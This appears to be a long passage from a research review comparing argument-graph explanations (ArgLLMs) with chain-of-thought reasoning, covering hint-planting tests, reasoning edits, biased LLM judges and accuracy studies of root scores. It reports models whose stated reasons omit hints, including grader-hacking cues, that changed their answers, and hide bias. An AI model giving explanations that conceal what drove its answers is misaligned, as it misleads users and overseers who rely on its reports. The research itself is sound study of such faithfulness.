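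Whether the decision-tree reply succeeds for a given system therefore depends on how much the inputs already contain the answer. Studies of concept-based models, which predict human-readable features and then compute an answer from them, have measured this as leakage, which is information about the answer that an intermediate value carries beyond its intended meaning.

### A claim about the procedure only

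Another defence is that Freedman and colleagues (2026) claim only procedural faithfulness, and that the rationalizer is no counterexample because its verdicts are also faithful to its arguments and scores. The defence works, but it means that any black box becomes procedurally faithful once somebody attaches two scored sentences to its output. Procedural faithfulness alone is therefore no reason to prefer a system to a black box.

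The papers also hold chains of thought to a stricter standard than argument graphs. The original ArgLLM paper says that language models cannot explain their outputs "in a way that reflects their 'reasoning' and knowledge", and that a chain of thought may not match how the model reached its answer. Dejl and colleagues likewise call chains of thought unfaithful because they misdescribe the "true internal reasoning of models". Yet both papers call argument graphs faithful because the verdict follows from them by a fixed rule. That rule is applied only after the model has finished, so it doesn't show whether the graph reflects what happened inside the model.

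The comparison between argument graphs and chains of thought changes when both are held to the same standard. Suppose a program reads the last line of a chain of thought, "Therefore, the statement is false", and outputs False. The answer is procedurally faithful to that line because a fixed rule computed it from the text, even though the line doesn't explain it. If the standard is faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning, the graph isn't guaranteed to meet it either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models' explanations of themselves are doubtful because models generate them by the same process as their predictions, without access to information about that process. Base scores are generated the same way, so when Mixtral outputs 85%, nothing in the procedure makes that number a report of why the argument seemed strong.

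*From Plausible to Actionable* also holds that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the generation of the explanation, since asking for reasons can change the answer. Argument graphs have an advantage here that the procedural defence understates, because a formula computes the decision from the graph and no model has to decide and then explain itself. The separation is clean for the arithmetic, but it does not extend to the judgement that one argument is worth 0.7 and the other 0.6.

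### Checking the argument instead of the mechanism

Cakar and Kristensson reject the demand for access to the mechanism. They argue that humans are black boxes too, since nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's reasoning. Society instead asks people for arguments and evidence that others can verify, and they argue it should ask the same of AI. They say their approach "is only concerned with the output".

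Cakar and Kristensson built a system on this principle for risk assessment. Several language model agents with different expertise write a report together. Software then extracts the statements, classifies the relations between pairs of them, and assembles an argument graph. The user supplies a list of facts, which join the graph as nodes that can attack statements but cannot be attacked by them. Any statement that a fact attacks goes back to the agents for revision. In a demonstration, Cakar and Kristensson planted facts that contradicted statements they had picked by hand, and the software found the contradictions. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it would catch errors that nobody had planted.

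This system can be checked because its facts come from a source outside the model. ArgLLMs have no such source. The model writes its arguments from memory, and in 2026 Freedman and colleagues left the use of outside evidence to future work. A user of an ArgLLM can look up whether Kepler's works were controversial, but not whether that argument deserves a score of 85%, and the verdict depends on the scores. If two arguments are both true and the model scores them at 0.7 and 0.6, a user who checks every sentence has still not checked the 0.1 gap that decides the verdict.

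Bowers and Ludäscher defend a similar position in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* and give an example where it fully holds. They asked an AI system whether 474,397,531 is prime. The system eventually produced a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of the number minus one (2, 3, 5 and 251, with 251 appearing three times) and a "witness" number that has to pass a few tests in modular arithmetic. Anyone can run the tests, and only a prime number can pass them, so it doesn't matter how the AI found the certificate.

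Recomputing a Pratt certificate proves that a number is prime, because no valid certificate exists for a number that is not. The rationalizer, however, can produce a valid argument graph for any claim and for its opposite, so recomputing the graph shows only that its arithmetic is correct.

Bowers and Ludäscher's other example shows the same limit. They gave a model four briefs from a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability rights campaigner could sue a hotel she never meant to visit. The model produced a graph of 40 arguments with 52 attacks and 40 supports, and then a script to verify the graph. The script confirms that every link joins two arguments that exist. Its last check is meant to test whether the arguments respect the order of the briefs, but as printed it compares nothing and reports success for every attack. The model's output included a note that an expert still needed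 to check the legal accuracy.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Cakar and Kristensson's argument shifts from explaining a decision to justifying it. An explanation identifies what produced the decision, while a justification gives reasons to think it right. If a mathematician guesses a theorem from a dream and then proves it, the proof justifies her belief but does not explain how she came to hold it. Conversely, a coin toss can completely explain a decision without justifying it. Bowers and Ludäscher make the same distinction using two terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery and the context of justification, and deliberately leave discovery to the AI.

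Work on formal argumentation often treats justification and explanation as the same thing. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) defines the explanation of a justified action as the fact that the argument for it belongs to the accepted set, because it has no attackers or because accepted arguments attack all of them. This is harmless if the framework is the whole decision procedure, since whatever justifies the action in the framework also produced it. If a language model fills in the framework, what justifies the action may not be what produced it, and "explanation" then covers both the calculation that produced the verdict and reasons that may not have produced the model's scores.

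Whether people need evidence or an explanation depends on what they want to do. Someone checking whether Kepler's works were banned in Spain needs good evidence, even if the model found it after it had reached its answer. An auditor who suspects that a system treats some group of people unfairly needs an explanation. The system could offer true arguments on both sides of each case and score them within a plausible range, and the unfairness would lie in a small, consistent leaning in the scores. Predicting how the system will behave on the next case also requires an explanation. Similarly, courts require judges to give reasons but also bar them from cases in which they have a stake, because sound reasons do not show that the stake had no influence.

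### A smaller unexplained step

The last reply is that the system has still improved even though the graph-building step is unexplained, because the unexplained part is now smaller and its location is known. There is good evidence that computing the verdict removes a fault. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on tasks in which a model fills in an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric for a chemistry answer, and then gives a result that should follow from it by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure, for example by changing a rubric item from true to false, and asked for the result again.

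The models' results often did not change to match the edited structure. On three of the four sets of tasks, the match rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower when Somov and colleagues required the result to match the structure both before and after the edit. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, matched its own step-by-step trace of a computer program in 74% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. Edits that corrected a mistake generally had less effect than edits that introduced one, which is a problem for anybody hoping to contest a decision. When the models passed the structure to an external tool that calculated the result, most of the mismatch disappeared. An argument-graph system always calculates the result outside the model, so a user's correction always reaches the formula.

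Knowing where the unexplained step is also lets researchers test it. They can paraphrase an argument and see whether its score changes, replace it with an irrelevant one, or ask another model to score it without telling that model which side the argument supports. If a model outputs only "True", there are no argument scores to test in these ways.

It is much less certain that the unexplained step is smaller. The rationalizer makes the entire original decision within the graph-building step, and with one argument on each side and a neutral root, the formula contributes only a comparison of two numbers to the verdict. The model still weighs the evidence, which is the part people usually want explained.

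*Latent Debate* (2025) tries to explain that part directly. It builds an argument graph to imitate how a language model reaches its own True or False answers, and measures how often the graph's verdict matches the model's. The reported match is strong, but it is measured, so the method gives up the guarantee of a match that made argument graphs attractive. Even a graph that always reproduced the model's answers could contain the wrong reasons, as Rudin argued about explanations of black boxes in general.

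## Experiments on free-text reasoning

Developers present argument graphs as an improvement on chains of thought, which many researchers treat as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset and estimated that 244 of them also described the reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42. How much an argument graph adds depends partly on how poorly chains of thought explain a model's decisions.

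### Planting a hint

The most common experiment is the cue test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Researchers measure the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions it.

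Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning rarely mentioned it. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which criticises how people have read such results, describes the logic: the biasing feature changes the answer while the content of the reasoning stays roughly constant, so the reasoning cannot be the whole cause of the answer.

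In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. It planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training made the models rely more on hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

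Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The table covers the five hints that added text to the question.

| Hint | What the model read | Answers that switched | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
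| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Formatting tags that list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Somebody got this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first. It changed only 186 answers and added no text that could be mentioned in the reasoning, so Young left it out of the comparison.

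Overall, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of the switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three possible reasons for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the two studies used different criteria to judge the reasoning.

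Chains of thought can also mislead without a planted hint. Arcuschin (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes, though not often, answered Yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the two arguments must support a wrong answer, and a user who saw only that one would have no sign of the contradiction.

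### What counts as mentioning a hint

The measured rates depend heavily on who or what reads the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 switched answers:

- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found a mention in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the cases it had missed, gave 82.6%.
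- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap was widest for the professor hints, where the search with the vote gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor in passing satisfies a word search even if it then claims to reach the answer independently. The ranking of the twelve models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the search with the vote and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

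Anthropic's 25% and 39% therefore can't be compared directly with Young's 69.7%, and no single number measures how unfaithful chains of thought are. But even the most generous classifier found no mention of the hint in about 17% of the switched answers.

Judging the reasoning is even harder when nobody has planted a hint and the reader doesn't know what to look for. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the written reasoning of the model Qwen3 and asked whether it was faithful. Across five sets of questions, the judge's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on faithful and unfaithful cases) was between 0.44 and 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector they trained on Qwen3's internal activity averaged about 0.75. A user who sees only the text has roughly the same information as the judge.

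### Editing the reasoning

Another kind of experiment keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model with 175 billion parameters answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually with three to six sentences of reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model gave the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning had probably not determined the answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.

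The results varied greatly by task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so it hardly needed it. But answers can also depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra. Larger models generally depended on their reasoning less.

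*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tried to make models depend more on their reasoning by splitting each question into smaller ones that the model answered first. Corrupting these intermediate answers changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted steps at different positions and found a "reasoning horizon", after which steps have less and less effect on the answer. It estimated that this point comes 70% to 85% of the way through the chain.

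Argument graphs do well on this kind of test because the formula recalculates the verdict after every edit. But a model can depend fully on its reasoning and still fail the cue test. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write three sentences in favour of B and then choose B because of them. Deleting the sentences would change the answer, but none of them would mention the professor. Lanham and colleagues likewise warn that reasoning that affects the answer may not be faithful.

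### Comparing causes with stated reasons

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) extended the cue test to all the facts in a question. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When only the genders were swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and very often cited skills and character traits, but never gender.

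To measure this, Matton and colleagues give each concept in a question, such as gender or age, two numbers. The first is its causal effect on the answer:

effect = average, over the concept's other possible values, of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same. In the nursing example, the probabilities for the two applicants change from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, a divergence of about 0.42. The second number is how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept mattered, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts. It is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

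Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of both social bias and the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The method relies on another language model to identify the concepts and rewrite the questions, so a clumsy rewrite could distort the measured effects. But unlike the cue test, it can detect false reasons as well as missing ones.

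### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, and support this with experiments on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. They reproduced the usual result that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They argue that a model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so any short text about it must leave things out.

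To test this, they generated 128 chains of thought per question. From those that ended in the hinted answer, they estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of up to 16 would mention the hint. If omissions come from lack of space, more attempts should produce more mentions. With 16 attempts, the chance of a mention of the professor hint rose to about 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made almost no difference for hints in metadata or visual marks, so lack of space does not explain those omissions.

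The 90% figure is also much higher than the chance that a user would see the hint mentioned. If each attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 90% of the time. A user normally reads one chain of thought, and about 87% of the time it would not mention the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's effect through the reasoning from its direct effect on the answer. Even a hint that the reasoning never mentioned could change what the model wrote, and the new text then changed the answer. This is good evidence that chains of thought affect decisions rather than just being added afterward. However, it also means that someone reading the reasoning may not learn that the hint influenced the answer.

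*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help predict what it will do. A second model predicted how the first would answer an altered question, sometimes with the first model's explanation and sometimes without it. For example, if a model's answer about which patient has heart disease depends on age, a good explanation should help the second model predict the answer when the ages change. The explanations improved the predictions, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They therefore seem to contain information specific to the model that wrote them.

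According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a model's thinking can be informative even when the chain of thought is unfaithful. The study's own results support this. It covers 10,506 cases in which the twelve open-weight models followed a misleading hint, and searches the thinking text and the answer shown to the user separately for words related to the hint.

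| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading the thinking would therefore have found a reference to the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone reading only the answer. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose thinking referred to the hint 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did. These figures are upper estimates of how often the thinking explained the answer, because a word search overcounts passing mentions, as the comparison of classifiers showed.

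An argument graph keeps only short arguments and numbers. If a model generates a page of reasoning before giving an argument a score of 0.7, that page is not part of the graph. Anyone can check the calculation, but the user may lose the text most likely to mention what influenced the score. A developer could keep both by storing the reasoning next to each score.

Planted hints are also a narrow test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. Few people would have thought to plant that cue. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted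 hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Results on planted hints may therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness elsewhere.

### Running the cue test on an argument graph

ArgLLMs use the same kind of model to write and score their arguments, so researchers could run the cue test on them too. They would first run the system many times on a claim without a hint, because the scores vary from run to run. Then they would add a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the claim is false, and run the system again. They would check which scores moved by more than the usual variation and whether any argument mentioned the professor.

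Suppose the supporter gets 0.7 and the attacker 0.6 without the hint. With a neutral root score, the claim's final score is 0.55 and the verdict is True. With the hint, the model writes the same two sentences but scores them 0.6 and 0.7, so the claim's final score is 0.45 and the verdict is False. The graph explains the calculation perfectly and carries the hint's whole effect, but the user sees only that the attacker was stronger. The system would pass if the model wrote an attacking argument such as "An expert in the field rejects this claim", because the user could then see the hint's influence and lower that argument's score.

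The arguments are usually one sentence long, so leaving out the professor would be unsurprising. That is a weak defense, though, because a user who asks why the attacker scored 0.7 sees only the sentence, and the same sentence scored 0.6 without the hint.

The test would be more sensitive on argument graphs than on chains of thought. Young had to drop every case in which the hint didn't change the multiple-choice answer. Base scores are numbers, so a drop in a supporter's score from 0.9 to 0.8 after a hint would be visible even if the verdict stayed the same.

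A hint could enter through the prompt for writing arguments or the prompt for scoring them. Researchers could add the hint to one prompt at a time and compare the effects. In the trained system of Freedman and colleagues, the model decides how many arguments to write, so a hint could change the number on each side as well as the scores. For the original ArgLLMs, Freedman and colleagues also considered a scoring prompt that shows the model the argument without the claim and asks it to explain its score. Under that prompt, a hint attached to the claim could affect a score only by changing the wording of the argument.

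No published study appears to have run this test on an argument-graph system. *Latent Debate* measures how often a graph's verdict matches the model's own, but this would not detect a hint that changed both verdicts.

The closest evidence comes from language models that judge other texts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and give a short reason. The study attached false labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. It used 100 pairs of explanations written for a general audience and 100 pairs of creative texts.

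On the explanations, swapping the dates changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, and GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On the creative texts, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the explanations, but their rates still changed by 37 and 32 points. Labels that attributed an answer to a human or a language model had smaller effects, and the models almost never mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found that the models instead justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

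*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested whether AI judges that inspect the record of another AI system's work are swayed by planted claims about what the verdict should be. Cues that asserted a fault moved the judges far more than cues that asked them to check for one, and claims attributed to an expert had the largest effect. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. In a test on argument graphs, a hint that the claim is false might likewise move the scores more than a hint that it is true, so the test should plant both.

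These results make it likely that hints would also change base scores, but they don't show by how much. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study compared two texts, whereas an ArgLLM rates one argument at a time, and the study used older models. The effect would probably also differ between argument-graph systems. In the treatment system by Dejl and colleagues, the model scores the arguments before it receives any patient's description, so a hint in that description could change only which arguments apply to the patient, not their scores.

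## Experiments on whether the arguments or the model's own score decide

Any influence on the model, whether a planted hint or its own bias, can affect the verdict most directly through the root score, the number the formula starts from. This direct effect is possible when the model estimates the root score, but not when the score is fixed at a neutral 0.5.

With a neutral root, as Freedman and colleagues note, the other arguments alone determine the claim's final strength. For the estimated root, according to the extended version of their paper, they prompt the model for its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the statement is correct, accurate and truthful, without mentioning any arguments. The prompt is almost word for word the one they use for a baseline in which the model rates the claim without an argument graph. An ArgLLM with an estimated root therefore starts from a black-box score,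 which the arguments then adjust.

Later systems differ in how they score the root claim. The trained system of Freedman and colleagues keeps the claim's score neutral, while ArgLLM-App, the web tool by Dejl and colleagues, has the model score the claim as well as the arguments. Users of the tool can choose the size of the graph and the formula, but not the root score. In the treatment system by Dejl, Williams and Toni, the choice between a neutral score and the model's own arises for every treatment considered.

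### How strong the arguments must be

Suppose the root score v is above 0.5, and let d be the net attack, meaning the pooled attack minus the pooled support. DF-QuAD then gives:

final strength = v − v × d = v(1 − d)

The verdict changes to False when this falls to 0.5 or lower, which happens when:

d ≥ 1 − 1/(2v)

With a neutral root, the right-hand side is 0, so any net attack satisfies the condition. With an estimated root, the arguments have to overcome a margin that grows with the model's confidence. The condition is symmetric for roots below 0.5, so a root of 0.3 needs as much net support as a root of 0.7 needs net attack. For quadratic energy, the second formula that Freedman and colleagues tested, the same derivation gives d ≥ √(2v − 1).

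| Root score | Net attack needed under DF-QuAD | Net attack needed under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under DF-QuAD, the arguments can overturn even a root score of 1, but only if the attack is much stronger than the support. With one argument on each side, an attacker scored at 0.8 overturns a root score of 0.9 only if the supporter scores below about 0.36. The scoring prompt encourages moderate scores, which makes gaps of that size less likely. If the two arguments have equal scores, DF-QuAD returns the root score unchanged, so the model's direct estimate alone determines the decision.

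With quadratic energy, the decision in small graphs depends even more on the root's own score. If the root has a score of 0.9, one attacker and one supporter, the decision flips only if the attacker scores at least 0.89 and the supporter scores close to 0.

In the Kepler example, the two arguments leave a net support of 0.15, which cannot raise a neutral root to the final 75% under either formula, so the model must have estimated the root, at about 0.71. The verdict is True with either root, but the root determines whether the user can change the verdict by rescoring the attacking argument. With a root of 0.71, even a score of 1.00 for that argument gives a net attack of only 0.15, about half of what is needed, and the claim stays at 0.60. With a neutral root, raising the score to 0.85 would have been enough. A user who saw only the two arguments and the 75% could not tell why changing the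 attacking argument's score had so little effect.

The example also suggests that the root score is not simply the model's direct answer. Mixtral answered False when asked whether the claim was true or false, but must have given about 70% when asked for its confidence. Small changes in the wording of the question can therefore change the root score.

### The ArgLLM accuracy results

Freedman and colleagues ran the main ArgLLM experiment on older models, from 2023 and 2024. They turned three existing question sets into True/False claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Each had 500 claims, half of them true. Seven models judged all three sets, and the larger GPT-4o judged only MedClaim, which makes 22 combinations of model and dataset.

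The averages below are calculated from the published accuracies of those 22 combinations, each counting equally.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o on MedClaim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, True or False | 67.3% | 85% |
| Direct confidence score, no arguments | 66.4% | 82% |
| Chain of thought | 68.9% | 85% |
| Three-argument graph, neutral root | 61.0% | 74% |
| Seven-argument graph, neutral root | 62.2% | 76% |
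| Three-argument graph, estimated root | 66.7% | 83% |
| Seven-argument graph, estimated root | 66.0% | 80% |

In the three-argument graphs, an estimated root beat a neutral one in 21 of the 22 combinations, by 5.7 percentage points on average. In the seven-argument graphs, the average gap was 3.8 points. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-3.5-turbo gained 14 points from the estimated root on StrategyClaim, while Gemma 7B gained at most 1 point on any dataset.

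The root prompt and the confidence baseline are nearly identical, so the table also gives a rough measure of what the arguments add to the model's own estimate. The arguments added only 0.3 points in the smaller graphs and lost 0.4 in the larger ones. Across the 22 combinations, the smaller graphs did better than the confidence score alone in 10, worse in 6 and the same in 6.

The arguments seem to help when the prompts suit the model. Freedman and colleagues chose their prompts in a pilot study with Mistral and Mixtral on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, where the arguments raised accuracy from 65.0% to 67.5%. In the main experiment, which used new claims, the smaller graphs again gained about 2 points for these two models on these two datasets. The average gain over the other 18 combinations was almost zero. Tuning the prompts for each model might give better results, as Freedman and colleagues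 suggest when they recommend training models for the task.

The paper concludes that ArgLLMs offer explanation and contestation without compromising accuracy. The results support this for the version with an estimated root, whose accuracy is within a point of direct answers and about 2 points of chain of thought. But the estimated root includes a direct answer, so the arguments don't fully determine the outcome. When the verdict rests on the arguments alone, accuracy falls by about 6 points.

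The root score is part of the graph like any other score, so the verdict still follows from the graph, and a user can read and change the score if the software shows it. But "the model rated this claim 0.71" gives the user no reason to believe the claim. To the extent that the root score decides a verdict, the explanation is a confidence score that the model could have given without building a graph.

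### What an accuracy gap can show

The 5.7-point gap is only a lower limit on the share of verdicts that change when the root score is neutral instead of estimated. On MedClaim, GPT-4o was right on 83% of the claims with an estimated root and on 74% with a neutral one, so the two settings must have produced different verdicts on at least 9% of the claims. They could have differed on as many as 43%, because two methods disagree on a True/False claim exactly when one is right and the other wrong, and the two settings were wrong on 17% and 26% of the claims.

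The comparison with the confidence baseline reveals even less about how often the arguments decide the verdict. If accuracy is 82% for the baseline and 83% with the arguments, the arguments could have reversed anywhere from 1% to 35% of the model's verdicts. In a set of 500 claims, for example, they could have corrected 5 errors and introduced none, or corrected 90 and introduced 85. The model's own score would decide almost every verdict in the first case, whereas in the second the arguments would often change the verdict but be wrong about as often as right when they did.

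A small gap in accuracy doesn't show that the root score had little influence, either. Gemma 7B's direct answers were right between 52% and 65% of the time, and a root score that uninformative could decide most verdicts without changing the accuracy.

Counting the verdicts that change, instead of comparing accuracies, would settle most of this question. With a stored graph, a researcher could do this without calling the language model again. They could set the root to 0.5 and recompute each verdict, then restore the root, delete all the arguments and recompute again. Some cases would still have no single answer. In the Kepler example, the root alone and the arguments alone both give True, so removing either leaves the verdict unchanged. Only the claims on which they disagree show which one prevails.

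### Arguments with nearly meaningless scores

A later experiment comes closer to separating the influence of the arguments from that of the model's own score. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) scored the arguments with several other measures of confidence but still asked the model for the estimated root score. One of the measures, Eccentricity, samples the model's output ten times and infers the model's confidence from how similar the samples are. It worked very badly for these arguments, so it is useful for testing how the system behaves when the argument scores mean almost nothing.

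The table gives averages over 18 settings, made up of three models, three datasets and two sizes of graph.

| How the arguments got their scores | Neutral root | Estimated root |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| Eccentricity | 50.8% | 64.4% |

With a neutral root, the Eccentricity scores gave verdicts no more accurate than chance. With an estimated root, the same method was as accurate as the properly scored arguments on their own, so almost all of that accuracy must have come from the root. A user would still have seen a normal graph, with a supporting argument, an attacking argument and a number beside each, and the formula would have produced every verdict from that graph.

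The bad scores did affect verdicts, though, so an estimated root limits the arguments' influence but does not remove it. With an estimated root, accuracy was about 4 points lower with the bad scores than with the model's own argument scores. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, it fell from 82% to 72% in the smaller graphs, so at least 9% of the model's verdicts there must have changed. This is unsurprising given the flip condition. Zhou and colleagues converted the Eccentricity scores to a scale that spreads them roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Two random argument scores on that scale would overturn a root of 0.7 about 26% of the time and a root of 0.9 about 15% of the time.

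These results come from small models. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting only once, so a difference of a point or two in a single setting means little. The 14-point difference between the two roots under Eccentricity is an average over many settings and is unlikely to be noise.

### Changing the root and keeping the arguments

Han and colleagues designed a cleaner test with Qnt-Arg, their system for judging debates. They varied only the root score and kept the arguments, links and other scores the same, so any change in the results had to come from the root score. The tests covered 2,186 True/False questions from six datasets, such as whether a reply changed somebody's mind, which side won a public debate, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote and scored the arguments. In the full system, the root score came from another model,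 Perplexity Decider, which returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

The table gives the results for graphs with two layers of arguments, with separate scores for each argument and its link and with a single score for both:

| Root score | Arguments and links | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider's estimate | Scored separately | 78.41% |
| Neutral 0.5 | Scored separately | 74.75% |
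| Perplexity Decider's estimate | One score for both | 76.72% |
| Neutral 0.5 | One score for both | 72.37% |

Replacing the estimated root with a neutral one lowered performance by 3.66 points when the scores were separate and by 4.35 when they were not. These drops are similar to the gap for the larger ArgLLM graphs, though on a different task and with much newer models.

The accuracy gained from an estimated root score depends on which model estimates it. When DeepSeek estimated the root, accuracy was 75.30%, only about half a point better than with a neutral root. Most of the gain from an estimated root therefore came from using a second model that was better at predicting these outcomes. Perplexity Decider reached 76.99% without a graph, and the arguments added 1.42 points, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186.

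With a neutral root instead of an estimate, Qnt-Arg reached 74.75% accuracy, slightly above the 74.38% that DeepSeek achieved by answering directly. This is surprising because ArgLLMs with a neutral root had lost about 6 points against direct answers, and it is evidence that a system can base its verdicts on the arguments alone without losing accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that a debate transcript already contains the arguments that the participants found worth making, while an ArgLLM judging a bare claim has to generate the arguments for both sides.

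The way of building the graph matters too. Han and colleagues ran the original ArgLLM method on the same debates with DeepSeek, and it reached 65.69% with three-argument graphs and 64.64% with seven, far below the 74.38% for direct answers. They used only a neutral root in this comparison, so we don't know how ArgLLM would have done with an estimated one. But the neutral root can't be the whole cause of its lower accuracy. The version of Qnt-Arg in the last row of the table also has a neutral root and a single score for each argument and its link, and it was nearly 8 points more accurate than ArgLLM with seven arguments. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg writes its arguments from the standpoint of the actual speakers.

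The scores and the formula also improved accuracy over the speakers' positions alone. Counting the speakers for and against gave 71.82% accuracy, compared with 78.41% for the formula. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the complete graph, including the scores and the Decider's estimate, and asked it for the answer, its accuracy was 75.07%.

### Counting the verdicts that arguments reverse

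Han and colleagues separately examined the claims on which Perplexity Decider was most confident, with a score of at least 0.8 for True or for False. On these claims, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones, lowering accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. These figures imply that there were about 1,270 such claims and that the arguments reversed the verdict on 58 of them, or fewer than 5%. So for more than half of the dataset, the verdict was almost always the one that the root score alone would have given.

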